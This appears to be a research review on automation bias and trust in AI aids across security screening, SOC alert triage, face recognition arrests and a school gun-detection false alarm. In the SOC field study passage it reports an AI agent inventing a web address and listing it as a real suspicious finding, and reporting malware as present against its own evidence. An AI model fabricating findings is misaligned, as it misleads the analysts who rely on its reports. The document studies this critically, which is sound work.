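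Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had eighteen graduate students screen bags with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one condition, they could examine only the bags the aid called dangerous. Students with the 70% aid found this unacceptable and wanted to check every "safe" image. Those with the 90% aid gave this condition their highest trust ratings, although the aid cleared three of every 30 forbidden items, so about one in 22 of its "safe" bags contained a weapon or blade. There were only six students at each accuracy level, and most differences in their ratings could be due to chance, but people may become comfortable with hidden clearances well before the error rate justifies it.

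### Asking a language model for help

A language model can produce an argument that a case is safe, whereas an explosives detector only draws a frame. Two small studies from 2025 examined people who could ask a language model for help with security decisions.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged six emails each, three alone and three with help from Llama 2. Another 24 participants, who knew computer science but had no practice in detecting intrusions, judged four samples of network traffic, two with help from GPT-4. With help, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also accepted the model's answers more readily when those answers sounded definite, whether or not they were right. A wrong "this email is legitimate" could therefore do more damage when it is worded confidently than when it is hesitant.

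The study can't show how much more. Participants judged about 100 emails and 50 traffic samples with AI help, and only some of the answers they received were wrong all-clears. The intrusion group always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of its improvement. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious unless convincing evidence showed otherwise, which probably made wrong all-clears rarer than with an ordinary chatbot. In pilot tests, models that agreed too easily had biased people's decisions.

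Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two groups of master's students, 11 without a language model and 10 who could use any model they liked. The clearest gain was on a legitimate message that most unaided students took for phishing. Only 18% of the unaided group recognised it as harmless, compared with 88% of those with a model. On one hard question about defence strategies, several students with a model chose a wrong answer. Pekaric and colleagues warn of automation bias, but because students chose their own models, the researchers did not control what advice each person received. The groups were also small, so the result on the hard question justifies little more than running a proper experiment.

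### A benchmark without wrong verdicts

A much larger study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, appears more reassuring. The Alliance, an industry association, had 148 people with experience in security operations investigate two alerts, and randomly assigned them either an AI agent from the company Dropzone AI or ordinary tools. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. They were also 22% and 29% more accurate, according to the Alliance's announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supports the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

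Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports smaller differences in accuracy, 97% versus 86% on the first alert and 85% versus 81% on the second. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The article also reports that both groups were about equally confident, and presents this as a sign that the improvement did not come from over-reliance.

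Equal confidence doesn't show whether participants checked the agent's work. If the agent was right about both alerts, a participant who checked every step and one who copied its conclusion would both get the right answer, and both might feel sure of it. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to include cases where the agent was wrong and compare the results with those of people who had not seen its verdict, as Bono did. The announcement, the Virtualization Review article and Dropzone's own account mention no such cases. Some participants who used the agent reached wrong conclusions, but none of the three accounts records whether the agent misled them or they rejected correct advice.

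The study could not test wrong all-clears because it deliberately used escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. One alert concerned unauthorised access to stored files, and the other a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Dropzone AI says such alerts have already passed initial triage, which its agents now fully automate. If an agent wrongly cleared an attack at that stage, the alert would never reach the analysts in a test like this one.

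## Acting on a false match or a false alarm

Police have arrested innocent people after false face matches, and armed officers handcuffed a student after software misidentified what he was holding as a gun. A false alarm should still be easier to catch than a false all-clear, because it brings the case to someone's attention. In Microsoft's trial, false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts' answers.

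When a system labels an unclear picture "match" or "gun", the reviewer looks for what the label describes. A reviewer given a ranked list of faces is inclined to choose one, even if the right person isn't on it. Each person who takes over the case may treat the previous step as confirmation, although everyone has relied on the same picture.

### How a "match" label changes people's judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with famous faces. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which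 supposedly came from a computer for one group and from a human for another. For every pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were correct half the time.

| Label | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Pairs of the same person judged "same" | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

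In a study by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted 25% of false matches when the label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people". The labels did not clearly change their ability to tell faces apart, since the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap. The "same person" label instead lowered their threshold for declaring a match, so they needed less likeness. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found in three experiments that wrong labels made people less accurate, and suspected that labels drew attention away from the faces. If Howard and colleagues are right that attention was not the problem, telling reviewers to look harder may not help much.

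Labels from a human and from a computer had almost the same effect, although 18% of respondents distrusted other people to identify a face and 8% distrusted computers. A detective whose colleague reports a match may therefore be swayed as much as the colleague was by the software.

The effect was modest, with the average rating moving by only 0.39 of a step on the scale. The paper's abstract describes a shift of a full step, but that figure applies to the middle of the scale. A label could turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain", but would seldom reverse a firm opinion. Labels may matter more when the picture is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces.

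Real systems are also right far more often than chance, which gives people a reason to follow them. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 people that a simulated system was right on 92.3% of the face pairs they would see. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether the faces matched. They then saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's 92.3%.

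On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long people had seen the faces. The published counts imply that people switched to the system's answer in about half of the cases where it rightly contradicted them and about two-fifths of those where it wrongly did, so they were poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. They switched to a wrong answer on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had felt sure. Half of the system's errors were missed matches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a false match.

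False matches are also hard to recognise without any label. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained reviewers on mistakes made by four commercial algorithms, without showing them the algorithm's verdict. The researchers compared photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of strangers that an algorithm would wrongly accept at a lower, medium or higher security setting. At the lower setting, an algorithm wrongly accepts up to one in 1,000 comparisons of different people, and at the higher setting, up to one in 100,000.

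Reviewers caught some false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings, where only close look-alikes get through. Their success also depended on which algorithm had made the mistake, although all four were similarly accurate. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs at each setting, so reviewers would probably do better with typical false matches.

A stricter setting can still be the better choice. If it cuts false matches from 1,000 to 100 while the share that examiners accept rises from 20% to 50%, accepted false matches fall from 200 to 50. But each remaining false match is then more likely to get past the examiner, so a detective who treats the strict setting and the examiner's approval as independent safeguards will be too confident in a match.

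### Candidate lists and photo lineups

Choosing from a list is harder than judging one pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

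Examiners can make more mistakes when they are given more candidates. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which face examiners from the Australian government found the right person less often, and picked the wrong one more often, when given longer lists. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the software returned 243 candidates and the examiner chose Williams, who was ranked ninth. The examiner's judgement, and not just the software's ranking, therefore made him a suspect.

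Details shown next to the faces can influence that judgement. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people acting as examiners compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates high, medium or low confidence scores. In another, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as already in prison when the crime took place and one as a former soldier. The researchers concluded that such information affects both how people see the faces and whom they choose. Some of it is useful evidence, since someone in prison could hardly have committed the crime, but it shouldn't make two faces look more or less alike.

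Police often show a witness the chosen candidate's photograph along with photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks the candidate, that choice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software selected this person for looking like the offender and the witness is judging much the same likeness.

Argueta and colleagues tested how the size of a face recognition database affects mistaken identifications in lineups. Participants first studied photographs of a man and later saw lineups of six faces. Some lineups included him. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger that face recognition software found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces stayed the same. The larger the database, the more often participants picked the innocent stranger, and the more confident they were in their mistake.

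The fillers were deliberately less similar, ranking 21st to 25th among the candidates from the middle-sized database, so a very close look-alike stood out. The effect may be smaller when police choose closer fillers. But police databases can hold tens of millions of images, so they can contain much closer look-alikes than the experiment's databases did.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can weaken a witness's choice as evidence. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six, raising the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If they pick an innocent look-alike 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. A detective who doesn't allow for how the suspect was found will give both picks the same weight.

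Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a lineup. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime. The victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the offender, but picked Woodruff from an old driving licence photograph. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to put a suspect found by face recognition in a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person. This stops police from using a lineup as the only check on a match, but it doesn't make the witness's choice any more independent of the search.

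### Aircraft identification with AI advice

In military identification, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

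People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a beginner's overconfidence in the technology. People also relied more on an adviser described as thoroughly tested. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing.

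These rates don't measure over-trust, because they count good and bad advice together. The task was also very hard for most participants. The average score was 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Participants who couldn't tell the aircraft apart had little reason to prefer their own answers to the advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see the features they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages are of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. In a statistical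 model, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. Its counts don't support this conclusion. It says the AI contradicted the person in the rounds it analysed. But the civilians completed about 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of all rounds, so they would have received advice in roughly 1,580 easier rounds, almost the same as the 1,592 analysed. The analysis must therefore include rounds where the AI agreed with them. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

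The lower rate of accepting wrong advice is more credible, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The difference in accepting wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also took part three years apart, and the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point.

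In this experiment, participants committed to an answer before they received advice. A police examiner usually starts from the software's list, so the list can influence their first impression.

### Arrests after a face match

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported in September that sheriff's officers in Jacksonville had wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the article. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. Even after a judge ordered the case expunged, a police report that should have disappeared remained. Payne links this and other wrongful arrests to faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, writes that police treated candidates from a search as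 probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate independently.

A case from nearby Jacksonville Beach shows how a match can outweigh contrary evidence. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away, but the police used the match as their key evidence against this alibi. Argueta and colleagues list the case among those where a witness also picked the wrong person from a lineup. Police can often check an alibi like this without relying on anyone's face, for example through phone or payment records. Dillon was later cleared and joined a lawsuit against the police department in June 2026.

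The clearest account of policy and practice comes from *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a lawsuit in Kentucky. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, a newsletter article (Uniting Now, 2026), summarises the events. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, using what seemed to be a false Texas driving licence, but the teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer searched with a picture from the bank's security camera, and the software returned two different people. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and whose old booking photograph was in the database. The other appeared in a Facebook profile.

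At least one of these matches had to be wrong, which was a reason to investigate further. The complaint does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio. It alleges that he failed to verify the identification adequately, although his department's policy treated a match as a lead that could not establish identity by itself. Osorio was jailed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

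On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established rights. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio had not shown any such violation.

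At this stage of a lawsuit, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Meredith has therefore not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. The ruling also does not settle how much corroboration is enough, or whether a lineup built around the match would count as corroboration.

Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained the arrest warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The official who approves a warrant is supposed to be an independent check, but can assess only what the detective reports. If the detective says only that the police have identified the suspect, and leaves out that software returned two different men, the official may not know to question a weak identification, and the error can pass from one to the other.

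*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) argues that face recognition alone should not be blamed for such arrests, because the technology is meant to support an investigation, and officers in the known cases often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. This is a fair account of the intended use, but according to Osorio's complaint, he was arrested under a policy that treated a match as only a lead. Such a policy works only if someone makes sure that officers investigate further.

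In March 2025, *Peepers & Pixels* reported at least seven known wrongful arrests after police face searches in the United States. By June 2026, CBS News had counted more than a dozen. The increase may reflect more arrests, more lawsuits or more attention from reporters.

This count isn't enough to calculate an error rate, which would be the number of wrongful arrests that followed a face match divided by all arrests that followed one. The count provides neither number. A case usually becomes known only if someone discovers that the police used face recognition and can show that they arrested the wrong person. The count therefore omits innocent defendants who plead guilty or never learn of the search. If 1% of the 2,878 arrests that New York police recorded after face searches had been wrongful, that city alone would have had about 29 cases. The known cases are equally compatible with a much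 lower rate, because nobody knows how many correct arrests followed a match.

### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Maryland, the reviewers recognised a false alarm within two minutes, but police came anyway. The school system had used Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns, since 2023. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside with teammates and holding a bag of Doritos. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* prints a joint statement by the school system and the police, with this timeline:

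| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

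Officers drew their guns on Allen, then handcuffed and searched him. They found no weapon.

Under the school system's procedure, trained safety staff decide whether an alert is real, and only they should ask the police to respond. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". Maryland's inspector general for education later found that 15 people had received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation.

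The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal had also tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds. The principal examined the evidence rather than blindly accepting the software's alert. But as with the face labels, someone who expects to see a gun may find one more easily in an unclear picture.

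The alert was then passed on with less doubt each time. Omnilert sent a possible threat for review, and the reviewers rejected it. By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A member of the police department had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes earlier, but news of the cancellation evidently did not reach the officers on their way to the school.

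The inspector general also found that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required anyone to notify the police. An Omnilert alert alone therefore implied a less than 1% chance of a threat that needed the police. The chance was lower still after three people had looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the description the officers received suggested that a threat was nearly certain.

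If alerts go to more people, someone may spot a real gun that the reviewers dismiss, but each false alarm also has more ways to reach the police. If, for illustration, each of 12 extra recipients has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a cancelled alert to the police, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.12%. Over 3,000 false alarms, police would respond unnecessarily three or four times, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alarm.

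School officials and Omnilert told The Banner that the technology had worked as intended. A company spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general instead said that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand.

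The defence is reasonable for the detector and its reviewers. Omnilert is supposed to send doubtful images to people, and they dismissed this alert quickly. But the system the school had bought also included the notifications, which alerted the principal without making it equally clear that the alert had been cancelled. A principal who believes that a student has a gun, and can't reach the safety office, has good reason to call the police. Blaming the principal alone would leave the notifications unchanged, and another principal could be misled in the same way.

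Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. That doesn't rule out bias, since software can produce more false alarms for one group without using race as an input. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups.

The school system said the inspector general's report confirmed its own review, and agreed to adopt the recommendations. It retrained administrators and police in November 2025, the same month that another false Omnilert alert led staff to move students at Parkville High School, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received in-person training before the Omnilert system went live, because the school system provided no attendance records.

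The report also recommends reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. These changes address the cause more directly than retraining, which doesn't help a principal who hasn't seen that the alert is over. An app could replace the alarm with the word "cancelled" on the screen the principal is already looking at.

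## How trust in the AI changes with use

People judge a tool partly by how well it has worked for them so far, so they can check a verdict carefully in the first week and accept or dismiss the same verdict without checking in the tenth. The Kenwood principal took a false gun alert seriously, but someone who had personally opened fifty false alerts might have ignored the next one.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's resulting behavior, which can differ from their trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

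Trust can be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See therefore also require trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the automation's capability does, and to be specific to each function and situation. If a tool is good at recognising known malware but poor at spotting hijacked accounts, an analyst who places the same moderate trust in all its verdicts will check too many of its malware verdicts and too few of its account verdicts.

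### Successes, noticed errors and unnoticed errors

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changes from one case to the next. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people chose, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Trust rose when the aid was right and fell by a larger amount when it was wrong.

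Trust in the aid also depended on how the whole task turned out. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. A correct one raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, presumably because the help was more obvious.

Reacting more strongly to errors than to successes can be reasonable. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, people see four successes for every error. Trust can settle only if an error lowers it about four times as much as a success raises it. If the two effects were equal, trust would climb to the top of the scale.

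Participants got feedback after every trial, so they could hardly overlook an error. SOC analysts often get no feedback. An analyst who accepts a wrong "safe" verdict sees the case close without trouble, just as if the AI had been right. The error gives them no reason to trust the AI less and may even increase their trust.

Lee and See describe a loop through which a small difference in initial trust can end with one person leaving everything to the automation and another doing everything by hand. People watch trusted automation less closely, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Someone who stops using a tool gets little new information about it and may never learn that it has improved.

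### The trust and performance loop

In *Position* (2025), Fan, Zhang and Yuan model this loop in two steps. First, a person decides whether to rely on the AI, based on its past performance, their confidence in themselves, the time available, and the risk and complexity of the task. They then assess how the AI performed, which affects the next decision.

Whether a person relies on the AI affects which of its errors they can notice. Someone who makes their own judgement can compare it with the AI's, but someone who relies on the AI has no answer of their own and notices an error only through its effects. A driver who never looked at a stop sign may still notice that the car is speeding up, but an analyst gets no such warning when the AI wrongly dismisses an email.

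In the simplest version of the model, only performance matters, and reliance is a weighted average:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest performance

Fan and colleagues' simulations use an α of 0.8, and the simulated person relies on the AI as long as reliance is at least 0.7. If performance counts as 1 when the AI seems right and 0 when it seems wrong, a success raises reliance from 0.9 to 0.92, and a noticed error lowers it from 0.9 to 0.72. A second noticed error in a row lowers it to 0.58, so the person takes over.

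Users count an error they don't notice as a success, so in the long run their average reliance equals the share of cases in which the AI seems right. If the AI errs in 20% of cases, average reliance is 80% for a user who notices every error, 90% for one who notices half, and 98% for one who notices one in ten. Users who rely more on the AI probably notice fewer of its errors, which increases their reliance further. Errors do the most harm when trust is high, because users are then least likely to check.

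The equation is an assumption that Fan and colleagues tested only in simulations. Real people may react far more to one dramatic failure than to several small ones.

Security research has paid little attention to such loops. Fan and colleagues started with 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to mislead a model. They searched titles and abstracts for 15 terms related to people, which left 5,719 papers. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human topics, such as trust, and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers, about one in a thousand of the original list, dealt meaningfully with human factors. The search would have missed papers that discuss users only in the main text, but even ten times as many would be less than 1% of the list.

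*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) provides some evidence of the loop in a security task, in which people triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool. Some accepted its recommendations almost automatically after a run of correct ones. Others stayed sceptical after early errors and kept overriding the tool even when it did better. The researchers attribute this split to people's early experiences, but also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the groups may have differed in whether they noticed the early errors. The description of the method doesn't give the number of participants, and not all of them were professional analysts, so the study is more useful for suggesting an explanation than for testing it.

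### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month field study in a large university's security operations center (SOC) that shows how analysts treat an AI in real work. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as junior analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion, around the routine they had learned.

The Companion starts from a ticket, the record of an alert. It searches the SOC's logs, looks up internet addresses in threat databases, and identifies the device involved and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read data from the SOC's systems but can't change them. Analysts can follow each step, ask questions and rewrite the Companion's instructions.

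The students first used the Companion for their own tickets. In the last four months they offered it to colleagues the security operations centre's (SOC's) managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk of unnoticed mistakes. Use was voluntary, and rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, with the growth coming after the Companion began attaching screenshots of its sources. One analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

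The researchers examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom had handled 100 of them. Analysts reused text from the Companion's draft in 98 final reports, or 91%. They kept its verdict in only 72 cases (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The published counts imply this comparison of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
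|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made the verdict less serious in 34 of the 36 cases where they changed it. They often knew something the Companion could not look up. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 involved alerts about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at this university often set up such connections, though they might be alarming in a bank.

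In the seven outright disagreements, the Companion called a case malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a computer had contacted an ordinary website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to an example of such malware as background. The Companion reported this malware as if it were on the computer, although it wrote in its own draft that no matching activity had turned up there. The other six were matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the analyst saw no need to call it an attack.

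On another ticket, the Companion invented a web address and listed it as suspicious. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in anything the Companion had looked up, but nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the mistake by asking where the address had come from. The researchers recorded no other invention in the 108 tickets, but one catch is little evidence of how often analysts would notice such mistakes.

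Banstola and colleagues think these results ease the concern that analysts over-trust AI. The reuse rate can't show whether they do, because analysts may copy a good draft with or without checking it. The changed verdicts are better evidence, because they show that analysts often formed their own view.

However, analysts did not change any of the Companion's 38 "benign" verdicts. A wrong "benign" verdict is the most dangerous kind of error to accept, and analysts in Microsoft's trial accepted nearly half of those planted. The Companion may have been right all 38 times, but no independent expert checked, so the records don't show whether any of those tickets were real attacks.

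Reuse also rose when analysts wrote the Companion's instructions themselves. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it described the same incident as the draft. A draft in the analyst's preferred format needs less editing, but the analyst may also read it less carefully, and either would raise the score.

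The analysts had special reasons to be careful, since they were experienced and used an experimental tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if management approved the Companion. Approval could make a wrong verdict feel like the organisation's mistake instead of the analyst's.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

Query logs also record how people use an AI, but they give less evidence of the consequences. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts used it as a chatbot, and it had no access to the company's internal systems. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day to more than 30, but it varied widely between analysts, one of whom sent about 600 of the queries.

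Analysts asked most often about computer commands (31% of queries), often to find out what a command did. They asked for help with writing in another 22% of queries, and for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves.

This is plausible, but the 4% figure may understate the model's influence. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether they improved analysts' decisions.

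The logs suggest that people don't always stop using a tool after noticing an error. Of 13 analysts who stopped within two months, one left after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request, but nine showed no sign of frustration. Two analysts outside this group kept using the model for months after apparent errors. They may have found it useful enough to put up with a few mistakes.

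### What analysts say in surveys

In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 SOC analysts. The analysts preferred tasks to be done entirely by people or fully automated, and had little interest in partial automation. The survey measured opinions, which can differ from what people do at work.

That resembles the extremes Lee and See describe, but it doesn't show that analysts reach them in practice. Those at the university used the Companion selectively, keeping its evidence but often changing its verdict. If the stated preference against shared work is widespread, it is still a problem for employers, because reviewing an AI's verdicts is shared work.

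The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that the share of practitioners using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). The share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. This suggests that people don't always abandon a tool when they notice its errors. But analysts may not be free to drop a tool their employer has bought, and wider use gives people more chances to see it fail.

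The sample probably overstates adoption across the industry, since all 536 respondents worked for organisations that were already introducing AI or planned to. Fourteen companies, including Microsoft and Google, sponsored the survey (SANS Institute, 2026).

About two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, while 32% said it never had. Those 32% may have had reliable AI, or they may not have noticed its errors. Only 25% of respondents tracked recall, so most had no regular measure of how many threats their AI missed.

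Respondents trusted AI more with some tasks than others. While 49% were confident in AI to classify threats without human review, only 30% were confident in it to confirm that a threat was real. Lee and See recommend this kind of task-specific trust, though the survey doesn't show whether it matched the tools' accuracy. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley says that a course can teach how tools fail, but not how much to doubt a particular output. People learn that through practice, ideally where mistakes do little harm.

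### Under-trust and ignored alarms

Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 people at a large international financial organisation, including security analysts and data scientists, and found that people did not use all the AI tools available. The reasons included mistrust, poor ways of giving feedback and worries about job security.

Reluctance to rely on AI can be reasonable rather than a sign of under-trust. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters described gains in efficiency, but they limited how much they let the AI do alone because it made errors and its work needed checking. Avoiding the tool is sensible if checking an answer takes longer than finding it. The posts are opinions from people whose jobs the researchers couldn't verify,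 and many concern models that are now old. Someone who still judges AI by a failure in 2023 may be under-trusting today's tools.

False alarms can cause under-trust even when people keep using the system. In *Humans and Automation* (2024), Tilbury and Flowerday link the growing number of automated alerts to analysts' reports of missing, ignoring or failing to act on critical ones. After many false alarms, an analyst can reasonably expect the next one to be false. This expectation becomes under-trust when the analyst dismisses alarms that are still worth checking because of the damage a real attack could do.

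Leaving alarms unopened can become self-reinforcing, as over-trust can. Suppose 4 of 200 alarms are real. An analyst who investigates all 200 learns that 2% are real. An analyst who opens half will find about two attacks. If they assume the 100 unopened alarms were false, they will estimate that only 1% are real, which seems to justify opening even fewer.

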